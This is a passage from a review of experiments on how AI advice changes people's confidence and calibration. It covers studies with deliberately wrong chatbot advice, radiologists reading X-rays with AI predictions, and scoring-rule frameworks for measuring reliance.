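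Whether declined questions count matters more without the AI, because people working alone declined 17% of questions. Their average confidence was 29.6, which is two points above their accuracy if every question counts (27.6%) and four points below it if only answered questions count (33.4%). Either way, their average confidence was close to their accuracy.

The other requirement is that a rating of 76 means a probability of 76%. The question, "How confident are you about your answer?", does not mention probability. But both groups could be well calibrated only if a rating of about 30 meant a 28% chance of being right and a rating of about 76 meant a 10% chance. No sensible reading of the scale would make a higher rating mean a lower chance.

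The Brier score is never lower than its reliability term, because resolution cannot exceed uncertainty. People with the AI therefore scored at least 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by rating every answer 50%. If everyone had given the average rating to every answer, the score would have been about 0.20 without the AI and 0.52 with it, a change of +0.32. The real change could differ, because people working alone may have been very sure of some wrong answers, which the averages would not show. Payment reduced the minimum score with the AI to about 0.32, mainly by making people more accurate. Their confidence fell by only 2.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

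### Advice that was right half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, whenever they liked. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each puzzle, made the chatbot either give the right answer or argue confidently for the tempting wrong one.

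In Study 1, people opened the chat for a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants gave one overall confidence rating at the end in Studies 1 and 2, and a rating after each puzzle in Study 3.

| | Accuracy | Confidence |
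|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no AI | 45.8% | 65.3 |
| Study 1, AI right | 71.0% | 77.0 (one overall rating) |
| Study 1, AI wrong | 31.5% | |
| Study 3, no AI | 52.7% | 77.5 |
| Study 3, AI right | 74.4% | about 82 |
| Study 3, AI wrong | 37.7% | about 82 |

These figures cover all puzzles where the chat was available, including those where people did not open it. In Study 3, one puzzle at a random position came without the chat and serves as the comparison.

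Much of the rise in confidence was justified by higher accuracy, so reporting only the rise makes the assistant look worse than it was. In Study 1, access to the AI raised average accuracy from 46% to about 51%, because correct advice raised accuracy more than incorrect advice lowered it. Confidence rose by about 12 points, so overconfidence grew from roughly 20 points to 26. In Study 3, overconfidence hardly changed, from 25 points to 26.

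Discrimination was the clearer failure. In Study 3, people were about equally confident whether the AI had given them a right answer or a wrong one, so they were overconfident by about 8 points in the first case and 44 in the second. A rating 10 points higher still went with 22% higher odds of being right, but the ratings did not show which advice had misled people. Similarly, in Study 1, overall confidence did not clearly fall among people who happened to get more wrong advice.

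The 80% figure overstates how often the AI changed people's minds. The wrong advice was always the tempting answer, and people without the AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many who "followed" it would probably have given the same answer alone. A better measure of the harm is the 14-point fall in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%. If the chat had no effect on people who left it closed, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles for which people opened it. The experiment also cannot distinguish people who worked through a plausible argument and missed the flaw from people who simply copied the answer.

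In Study 2, half of the participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the AI, the limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the time limit, people who used the chat at least twice got 71% right when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong. They had chosen to use the chat, so they may have differed from other participants in other ways.

In Study 3, one group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and was told immediately whether each answer was right. People in this group rejected 42% of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20% in the other group. Their accuracy with wrong advice rose from 31% to 46%, but their accuracy without the AI rose more, from 42% to 64%. The payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles but did not reduce how far wrong advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved alone.

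### Asking the same person at each stage

Recording an answer and a confidence rating both before and after the advice shows where in the process confidence changes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 master's students tried to find the missing panel of a pattern in up to 16 visual puzzles. After the AI's answer, they saw an explanation, which was either written or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI.

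| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy by 13 points and left confidence almost unchanged. The explanation then raised confidence without improving accuracy. This rise may have been false confidence, or it may have been a delayed response to the earlier gain in accuracy. Over the whole process, accuracy rose by 12 points and confidence by 0.15 on a five-point scale, but ratings on such a scale can't show whether confidence rose too much. No group gave a third rating without seeing an explanation, so some of the rise after the explanation may have come from being asked again.

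The sample was small, and a block of eight puzzles ended early once a person's first answer had differed from the AI's four times, so people who often disagreed with the AI contributed fewer puzzles. When they disagreed, people who had started at the lowest confidence switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, and those who had started at the highest switched 36% of the time. Initial confidence therefore affects how much influence the advice has, which is a reason to record it even in a study mainly about accuracy.

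Explanations did improve accuracy in another experiment by the same researchers. They gave 80 students logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with AI answers, 60% of which were right. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% of the questions right, and those who also saw its written explanation got 72.5%. The students who saw explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. Readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question, which is harder to do with a description of a pattern of shapes. The researchers did not record confidence, so it is unknown whether it rose along with accuracy.

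Confidence rose without any net improvement in accuracy in an experiment on political news. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, had 124 people each label three short news extracts as left, centre or right, then label them again after seeing the AI's label and its reasons. The reference was the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to each publisher. Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7. The rise was almost the same whether the AI's label matched the reference (0.46) or not (0.45).

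Participants changed 51 of their 372 labels. Nineteen changes were to the reference label, 19 were away from it, and 13 were from one non-matching label to another, so the number of labels matching the reference stayed at 173. Detailed explanations led to changes in 20% of cases and brief ones in 8%, but neither clearly raised confidence more than the other.

These labels are less certain than the answers to a puzzle, because a reader can reasonably find a left-wing outlet's article neutral. Two trained annotators working without the AI matched the publisher's leaning on 90% and 82% of the articles. The participants also read each extract a second time, which might make anyone more confident, and no group reread the extracts without the AI. Wang and colleagues therefore show that confidence rose whether or not the AI matched the reference label, but not how much of the rise came from the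 AI.

### Confidence after good and bad decisions to follow advice

A person can be right to ignore advice and still give a wrong answer, so some researchers score the decision to follow or ignore advice separately from the answer. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people and analysed data from 397. Each participant answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then after receiving advice from GPT-4o. Participants received good and bad advice at random. The researchers compared ordinary advice with three modified forms, which added a disclaimer, highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high, or left readers to work out the recommended answer.

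On the LSAT questions, accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it. When the advice differed from their first answer, people's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. Part of this apparently very poor judgment may come from how the cases were grouped. Confidence tended to rise more when people adopted the advice than when they kept their own answer. If adopting the advice made up a larger share of the wrong decisions than of the right ones, confidence would rise more after wrong decisions even if it were unrelated to the quality of the advice.

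The comparison is fairer when it covers only people who switched to the AI's answer. Among them, confidence rose less after bad advice than after good advice in the group that had seen a reminder to verify the information. The other groups showed no reliable difference. On the LSAT questions, the reminder also helped people choose when to switch. They adopted 66% of good suggestions and 56% of bad ones with ordinary advice, and 71% of good suggestions and 44% of bad ones with the reminder.

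This is encouraging for a measure that is so easy to add, but the disclaimer did not help in the same way with the jars. Bo and colleagues also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and the two results for the disclaimer had p-values of 0.04. They note that people might learn to ignore a warning that appears every time.

### Judging a whole performance

Some studies ask people how well they did overall instead of how sure they are of each answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) starts from the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. It argues that with AI help, self-assessments rise and become more alike across skill levels, while performance also rises but by a different amount. If so, people's estimates of their own scores would be less useful for identifying who had done well.

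An overall estimate of how many answers are right is easy to check, because both the estimate and the score are counts, but it does not show which answers people were too sure of. People may also base the estimate on their general beliefs about the assistant. Someone who estimates 16 right out of 20 could be assuming that the AI is right 80% of the time, without having noticed anything about the particular answers.

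*Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports an experiment in which people made diagnostic decisions with different kinds of support. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among people without support. Those who handed over the judgment to the AI became overconfident, while those who handed over both the remembering and the judgment became underconfident.

One possible reason is that people who do part of the work take credit for the result, while those who do almost none feel that the answer isn't theirs. Another is that fuller support raised accuracy more than it raised confidence. The two explanations call for different remedies. To tell them apart, researchers need to look at changes in confidence and accuracy separately, since underconfidence can grow even while confidence is rising.

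### When confidence does not rise

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos, and their confidence was virtually the same with and without an AI assistant. Their confidence was somewhat lower when they had not watched the relevant part of the video, so the ratings could detect differences. But a helpful assistant substantially improved the accuracy of people who had not watched the relevant part. When the researchers replaced it with a deceptive one in the last round without telling participants, these people's accuracy fell to around 20%.

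This is good evidence that access to an AI does not always make people more confident. But their confidence became much less justified, because it stayed the same while their accuracy fell to 20%.

The AI's answer alone also left average confidence almost unchanged among the students solving visual puzzles. This may be because they sensibly became more confident when the AI agreed with them and less confident when it disagreed, so the changes canceled out in the average.

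### Why the results differ

In studies with figures for both confidence and accuracy, confidence rose whether accuracy fell, stayed the same or improved, but the size of the rise varied considerably.

| Study | Confidence, without or before AI | With or after AI | Accuracy, without or before AI | With or after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2, unpaid | 29.6 of 100 | 75.9 | 28% | 10% |
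| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | 65.3 of 100 | 77.0 | 46% | 51% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | 77.5 of 100 | 82.2 | 53% | 56% |
| Staged visual puzzles | 3.66 of 5 | 3.81 | 37% | 49% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5.29 of 7 | 5.75 | 47% | 47% |

Starting confidence probably explains some of the variation, because people who already feel nearly sure have little room to rise. On the three 100-point scales, confidence rose by 46 points for people who would otherwise have been at about 30, 12 points for those at 65, and 5 points for those at 78. The wording and timing of the ratings also differed between these studies, so this is only a rough pattern.

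Whether people can check the advice also matters. Participants given a logic puzzle could try to solve it themselves, and many left the chat closed, but those who had forgotten a film or never seen it had only the AI's answer to go on. In the staged experiments, people's first answers may have anchored them, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues asked for an answer only once, after giving people the chance to see the advice.

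The way the AI presents its answer may also contribute. In an experiment described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments gave reasons and sounded sure even when it was wrong. In the visual puzzles, people first saw only the AI's answer and were told that it had been right about 76% of the time. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. This fits the earlier finding that people are more confident in answers with longer explanations, although a simpler possibility is that their confidence rose because they were questioned repeatedly.

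No study has directly tested any of these explanations across the different tasks. An experimenter could test several at once by giving the same advice on easy and hard questions, with and without reasons, and asking a random subset of people to answer before they see the advice.

### What deliberately wrong advice can show

Wrong advice is useful because it lets researchers distinguish following an assistant from benefiting from it. Marcoccia and colleagues show that people will replace "I don't know" with an unsupported answer and become much more confident. They can't tell whether this happens because people trust the AI, because having an answer available makes people less reluctant to commit, or because fluent text removes the feeling of not knowing.

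The size of the harm, however, depends on how often the advice is wrong, and the researchers chose that rate. People who copied every answer and rated their confidence at 76 would have been perfectly calibrated on average with an assistant that was right 76% of the time, but underconfident with one that was right 90% of the time. With the 90% assistant, they would also have done better to copy an answer than to say "I don't know", since under the payment rule each copied answer would have earned them 8 cents on average instead of nothing. The leading models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) often got the film questions right, apart from the hardest one.

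Shaw and Nave's results allow a rough estimate for a better assistant, because they report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. If the AI is right on a share q of the puzzles and people react as they did in Study 1, their accuracy will be

31.5% + q × 39.5%.

Their confidence was 77%, so they would have been more overconfident than people without the AI, who were overconfident by 19.5 points, only if the assistant had been right less than about 66% of the time. If the assistant had been right 90% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 67% and their overconfidence about 10 points, half that of people without the AI.

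The estimate assumes that a better assistant would not make people more confident, but it might well do so. People might also consult it more often and check it less. Even if average overconfidence fell by half, the remaining errors would be hard to notice. The assistant would be wrong on a tenth of the puzzles, and people would still get only about a third of those right. In Study 3, people were as confident when the assistant was wrong as when its advice was good.

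## Experiments that score probability reports, and comparison with an ideal user

Only a few experiments on AI assistance collect probabilities instead of ratings, and some of those then score something else.

### Who benefits from a calibrated AI

In the face-age experiment by Caplin and colleagues, 732 people saw 160 photographs and stated the probability that the person in each was over 21. Half of the people shown were. One randomly chosen answer determined each participant's chance of a $5 bonus under the binarized scoring rule. A random 493 participants saw an AI's probability next to half of the photographs, and the other 239 never saw it. The AI was well calibrated on these photographs and more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Participants who used it knew that it was calibrated, better than the average person, and worse than the best.

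Caplin and colleagues define ability as the share of faces a person classifies correctly when a probability above 50% counts as "over 21" and one below 50% counts as "under 21". A report of exactly 50% counts as half right. A person's confidence in a classification is the probability they gave to the answer they thought more likely. Calibration is the gap between a person's average confidence and their ability, written as a negative number whether they are overconfident or underconfident. Zero is perfect, and someone who is 76% confident on average but right 66% of the time has a calibration of −10 points.

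The researchers measured people's ability and calibration on photographs they judged without the AI, then used both measures to predict their accuracy on photographs they judged with it. The AI raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 72.4%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 percentage points more from the AI, which is 20% of the average benefit. People with higher ability gained less because they had less room to improve. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most, at nearly 10 percentage points.

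When working alone, about 80% of people were overconfident, and the average overconfidence across everyone was 10.6 points. For an overconfident person of a given ability, being better calibrated means being less confident. So the result may largely reflect that people who doubt themselves give the AI more weight. Consistent with this, more confident people did relatively badly on faces that the AI got right, and less confident people did relatively badly on faces that it got wrong. With the AI's help, 68% of users were still less accurate than if they had always followed it.

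The experiment randomized who saw the AI but not who was well calibrated, so a trait other than calibration could explain part of the difference. Controlling for scores on a reasoning test barely changed the estimate. The AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 34%, and Caplin and colleagues calculate that the reduction would have been 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. Their calculation assumes that calibration itself causes the benefit.

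The main outcome is accuracy at a threshold of 50%, so it does not change when someone goes from 55% to 95% on the same face. The 20% figure therefore describes who got more answers right with the AI, and doesn't measure whether the AI made anyone's probabilities better or worse.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested whether improving people's calibration would help them use an AI. They first tried three methods without any AI: asking people to think the opposite, asking them to treat their answers as bets, and giving them feedback on their calibration. Thinking the opposite and feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy, as measured by expected calibration error (ECE), but people found thinking the opposite demanding and disliked it. In a further study with an AI, calibrating people's self-confidence improved their performance and made them reject correct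 advice less often, but it did not make them accept incorrect advice less often. One would expect this if the training mainly made people less sure of themselves, since self-doubt doesn't help them spot the AI's errors.

### An accurate AI that did not help radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and state the probability that each patient had various conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a condition as present if the average of five specialists' probabilities for it was above 50%.

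The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve their performance, but the specialists had also seen the history, which may have made it easier for radiologists who saw it to agree with them. The radiologists' probabilities moved towards the AI's predictions. Seeing the predictions improved their performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was unsure. It also improved their performance when they were unsure themselves and worsened it when they were confident.

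These losses are too systematic to put down to bad luck. Someone who uses extra information correctly can't expect a worse score, so the radiologists must have combined the AI's predictions with their own knowledge incorrectly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

log-odds reported with the AI = b × (log of the strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds warranted by the radiologist's own information).

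The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the patient has the condition than when the patient does not. For an ideal user, who combines all the information correctly, b and d are both 1. The ideal user also measures the strength of the evidence only among patients who look the same to them. Suppose a radiologist has already raised their probability because of a shadow on an X-ray, and the AI gives a high probability because of the same shadow. The AI's prediction then adds little, and a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence counts the shadow twice.

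In the version of the equation that best fitted the data, the radiologists made both kinds of error. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own (b was smaller than d), and they treated it as independent of what they had already seen. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, only the second error can explain the harm, because someone who only underweights the AI still moves in the right direction and always benefits, while someone who double-counts evidence can end up further from the truth than before.

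They then worked out who should diagnose each patient, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. The best policy assigned most patients to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI. It would assign many more to radiologists using the AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment.

The people guessing ages gained 7 points from an AI that also outperformed most of them. This may be because they had little expertise and were right only about two-thirds of the time, so moving towards the AI usually helped.

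### An overconfident forecasting assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities more than five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights in operation on the last day of 2023. Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo. One group's version had instructions to reason like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional forecasting record, while the other's had instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group used an older, weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts.

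People who used the superforecasting assistant made forecasting errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and those who used the overconfident assistant made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. One question had a large effect on the comparison, as these average errors show (in standard deviations of the control group's errors).

| Average error | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
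|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Bitcoin hash rate only | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Other five questions | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The hash rate measures the computing power behind Bitcoin, and the correct figure was very large. Some people seem to have forecast the price of a bitcoin instead. People with the overconfident assistant were less likely to do this, and their median forecast was about 100,000 times higher than the others', which put it closer to the truth. Without this question, errors were 41% smaller than in the control condition for people with the superforecasting assistant and 29% smaller for people with the overconfident one, and the difference between the two assistants was statistically significant. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so this ranking needs to be tested again in a new experiment.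 With or without the question, people with either assistant forecast more accurately than the control group.

The experiment does not show that an overconfident assistant improves people's probabilities, because participants gave a single number for each quantity and the researchers scored it by its distance from the truth. They used Brier scores only in a short test of forecasting skill beforehand. An assistant that forecasts 110,000 flights with certainty leads to the same single number as one that forecasts 110,000 but treats 90,000 as plausible, so this measure does not penalize exaggerated certainty. Because the control group also had a chatbot, the results also do not show how much better or worse people would have done without AI.

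To measure overconfidence about a quantity, an experimenter could ask for probabilities at several thresholds, such as the chance of more than 100,000 flights. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of forecasting systems, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) list the continuous ranked probability score for such forecasts. This score adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, so it penalizes a range that is too narrow as well as one centred in the wrong place. They also report that systems that search for evidence have come close to the accuracy of human forecasters on some sets of questions, but still have calibration problems. A repeat of the experiment with a current model would therefore need to score people's uncertainty as well as their best guesses.

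### Showing uncertainty, or evidence without a recommendation

A developer could try to prevent overconfidence by showing people how uncertain each prediction is. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 445 people, who judged, for example, whether a student would pass or fail. Some had no AI, some saw its prediction, and some saw the prediction with a display of its uncertainty. The prediction improved accuracy considerably, and the uncertainty display added a smaller improvement that was barely significant (p = 0.049). Confidence tracked accuracy most closely in the group with the display.

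People rated their confidence from 1 to 5, so the closer link shows better discrimination, but their calibration is unknown. The paper's Brier scores measure the quality of the AI's uncertainty estimates. The researchers used the correct answers to check those estimates before showing them, which a developer can't do for a new case. Participants also learned whether they were right after each answer, which may have helped them learn to read the display. The results therefore show what a very good display can do under favourable conditions. In a second experiment with 600 people, it made no difference whether the display gave a single estimate or a distribution, or whether it used a needle or a set of dots.

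Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested leaving out the AI's recommendation. They asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Participants divided 100 points of likelihood among the three prices, so the researchers could calculate Brier scores. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

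The experiment's "weight of evidence" is a logarithm like the one in Agarwal and colleagues' equation. For a feature such as a house's age, it is the log of how many times more likely that feature is among houses in one price range than among the rest. The weight is positive when the feature is evidence for that price range and negative when it is evidence against it.

| What people saw | Brier score | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
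|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.290 | 82% | 74% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 0.295 | 59% | 54% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.267 | 76% | 53% |

People who saw the evidence for all three prices had statistically significantly better scores than each of the other groups, because the full evidence helped them judge when to side with the AI. Their agreement with the AI was 22 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 8 points among people who saw the recommendation and 5 points among those who saw only the evidence for it. Hiding the recommendation without showing the full evidence mostly made people agree with the AI less often.

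Le and colleagues scored the likelihood people gave to their chosen price, and every group's average was still worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by giving 50% every time. Nobody answered without help, so it is unknown whether the groups did better or worse than people working alone. The researchers also picked houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which meant that agreeing with it hurt people's scores much more than it would with a more accurate AI. In a smaller follow-up study, the evidence for one house pointed to the wrong price, and every participant followed it.

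### How well people could have done

A better score than another group's does not show whether people made good use of the advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman compare people with an ideal user who either keeps their own first answer or adopts the AI's. Their framework has three reference points:

- The rational baseline is the score from always keeping one's own answer or always adopting the AI's, whichever is better.
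- The rational benchmark is the best expected score from choosing between the two answers case by case, given everything in the question and both answers.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best expected score for someone who adopts the AI's answer as often as the real person did, but on the most suitable questions.

For example, suppose a person and an AI answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 60 and get 54 of those right. They disagree on the other 40. On 30 of these, the AI is right 24 times and the person 6 times. On the remaining 10, which involve something the person knows about, the person is right 8 times and the AI twice. The person adopts the AI's answer on 35 of the 40 disagreements and gets 27 of the 40 right.

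| | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 68 |
| Always adopting the AI's answer (rational baseline) | 80 |
| The person's actual result with the AI | 81 |
| Adopting it on the best 35 disagreements (mis-reliant benchmark) | 83 |
| Adopting it on the best 30 disagreements (rational benchmark) | 86 |

The person beats the AI, which many researchers would count as a success, but gets only one of the six right answers available beyond the baseline. The person loses three by adopting the AI's answer too often, the difference between 86 and 83, which Guo and colleagues call the reliance loss. The person loses two more by adopting it on the wrong occasions, the difference between 83 and 81, which they call the discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the six available answers, giving 0.5 and 0.33, so that researchers can compare experiments.

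The two losses call for different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is overall could reduce the reliance loss, but people need information about individual cases to reduce the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with LSAT questions, people adopted the AI's answers more often than they should have, but nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which answers to adopt. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user could hardly improve on copying it. That experiment therefore could not have shown people and the AI doing much better together than the AI alone.

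Only the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, collected probabilities. Participants estimated the chance that a defendant would be arrested again, and Guo and colleagues scored each estimate as one minus its squared error. People who gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss than people who saw the AI's estimate from the start. A before-and-after test has to ask for a first estimate, and asking for it can change how people use the advice.

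### How much an AI's agreement should raise confidence

The framework assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's. Guo and colleagues note that this assumption may not suit tasks where people can report any number. With probabilities, the best report may even be higher than both the person's original report and the AI's.

Suppose a calibrated person thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true, and an AI that is right 75% of the time says it is true. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is right equally often whether the person is right or wrong. Out of 100 such statements, 60 are true, and the AI says "true" for 45 of those and for 10 of the 40 false ones. The statement is therefore true in 45 of the 55 cases where the AI agrees with the person, so the correct probability is 45/55, or 82%. The AI says "false" for the other 45 statements, and 15 of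 those are true, so the correct probability when it disagrees is 15/45, or 33%.

The person starts at 60%, which is 0.41 in log-odds. The AI's agreement adds ln 3, or 1.10, bringing the total to 1.50, which is a probability of 82%. Someone who gave the AI's evidence half its proper weight would end at 72%, which is too low but still better than staying at 60%.

The table shows how much worse a person's expected score is, after the AI agrees, than if they had reported 82%.

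| Report after the AI agrees | Added Brier penalty | Added log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (ignoring the AI) | 0.048 | 0.110 |
| 75% (copying the AI's accuracy) | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 82% (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 0.113 |
| 100% | 0.033 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, someone who jumps to 95% does better than someone who ignores the AI and stays at 60%, because 95% is 13 points from the correct probability and 60% is 22 points from it. Even a report of 100% does better than 60%. Under the log score, 95% does slightly worse than 60%. So whether overshooting scores better than ignoring good advice can depend on how heavily the rule penalizes confident errors.

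Over all 100 statements, including those where the person and the AI disagree, the person's expected Brier score is 0.24 if they ignore the AI and 0.182 if they use it perfectly. Someone who treats the AI as 93% accurate would report 95% after agreement and 11% after disagreement, and would score 0.215. This person is badly overconfident but still scores better than they would without the AI. They would score better still, at 0.1875, if they copied the AI and reported 75% or 25%. Perfect use of the AI improves on copying by only 0.006, so an experimenter with these participants could expect very little benefit from combining the person's judgment with the AI's.

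### Testing independence, and the data an ideal user needs

These figures hold only if the person's errors and the AI's are independent, but people and AIs often find the same questions hard. For example, the person could still be right 60% of the time and the AI 75%, but the AI could be right more often on the questions the person gets right than on the ones the person gets wrong.

| Out of 100 statements | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
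|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 54 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 19 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 21 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 6 |
| Chance of being right when they agree | 82% | 74% |

Agreement is now more common but less informative. Reporting 95% adds 0.044 to the Brier penalty, while staying at 60% adds only 0.020, so overshooting is worse than ignoring the AI. An experimenter who wrongly assumed independence would set the ideal report too high, at 82%, and miss part of people's overconfidence.

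A simple way to test whether a person's errors and the AI's are independent is to compare the AI's accuracy on questions that people got right on their own with its accuracy on questions they got wrong. If the errors are independent, the two figures are the same. In the example of overlapping errors, they are 90% and 52.5%. 100 questions are enough to detect a gap that large, but an experimenter would need about 600 to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 points. The comparison should cover questions to which people gave similar probabilities. If it mixes easy and hard questions, the errors may overlap only because both the person and the AI do well on the easy ones.

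With enough data, researchers don't need to assume independence. They can measure how often statements were true for each combination of a person's unaided probability and the AI's prediction, and use that frequency as the ideal report. This also corrects for people whose unaided probabilities are badly calibrated. For each question, researchers need the probability the person gave alone, the AI's prediction, the probability the person gave with the AI, and the correct answer.

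Agarwal and colleagues used machine learning to estimate these frequencies, and they needed each radiologist to judge the same patients with and without the AI. In one version, radiologists did this over four sessions at least two weeks apart, so that they would forget their earlier answers. Their reports moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, which suggests that the breaks worked. In another version, radiologists judged every patient first without the AI and then with it. The AI's prediction could not have affected their first judgment, but any change could partly come from reading the case twice.

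More detailed combinations increase the risk of overestimating the ideal user's score. If each combination occurs only once, an ideal user fitted to the data gets a perfect score. Guo and colleagues treat that unattainable score as an upper limit on the best possible score. They get a lower limit by grouping similar cases and checking that the results hold on cases they left out.

The ideal user also knows exactly how often the AI is right and on which cases, and real users may not. The radiologists saw 50 example cases and figures on the AI's past performance, but Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI's predictions related to the truth. Researchers could investigate this by asking people how often they expect the AI to be right, both overall and on the questions they would get wrong themselves.

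## Tests taken after the AI has been withdrawn

When someone gives a probability with an AI's advice available, the number reflects both their own judgment and the advice, so it doesn't show whether their judgment has changed. To find that out, researchers have to take the AI away and ask new questions, since people may remember its advice on the old ones.

Confidence that is justified with an assistant may not be justified without it. Suppose a person gets 60% of questions right alone and 90% with an assistant, and gets used to being 90% sure. They are perfectly calibrated while they have the assistant, but if they still say 90% when working alone, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points. Scoring a second probability judgment made with the advice in view would not detect this overconfidence.

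### One AI shown in three ways

The white-blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* had 300 novices judge cells first with feedback, then with an AI's predictions, and finally with neither. Hegeman and colleagues told the novices that the AI was right about 94% of the time and that they could use its predictions to learn to judge probabilities better.

Each group of 100 people saw the same AI's predictions in a different form. One group saw its original probabilities. The AI had learned to predict the probabilities that skilled annotators gave to each cell, so its probabilities were about as close to 50% as theirs, even though its high accuracy justified more extreme ones. For a second group, the researchers used a linear-in-log-odds curve to make the probabilities more extreme, to match the AI's accuracy. More than 80% of these recalibrated probabilities were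 at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

| What people saw | Reliability, before and after | Resolution, before and after | Slope α, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative probabilities | 0.063, 0.041 | 0.058, 0.068 | 0.291, 0.547 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062, 0.068 | 0.059, 0.061 | 0.275, 0.276 |
| No probabilities | 0.067, 0.067 | 0.047, 0.052 | 0.285, 0.333 |

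Only the people who saw the conservative probabilities became better calibrated. Their reliability improved by 0.021 more than the no-probability group's and by 0.026 more than the recalibrated group's, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Their accuracy did not improve clearly more than the other groups'.

Half of the cells were blasts, so the uncertainty term was 0.25 throughout, and combining the parts gives an approximate Brier score. All three groups started slightly worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% for every cell. The conservative group improved from about 0.255 to 0.223, but the other two were still worse than 0.25 at the end (0.257 and 0.265).

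The slope of the calibration curve is below 1 when reports are too extreme, and its change shows that the conservative group became less overconfident. If we ignore the small β, the share of blasts among cells that this group put at 90% rose from about 65% to about 77%, so the group was still too sure. Almost half of all reports in the first phase were at most 10% or at least 90%. In the final test, this share fell below 40% for the conservative group and hardly changed for the others.

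### Whether people learned which cells are hard

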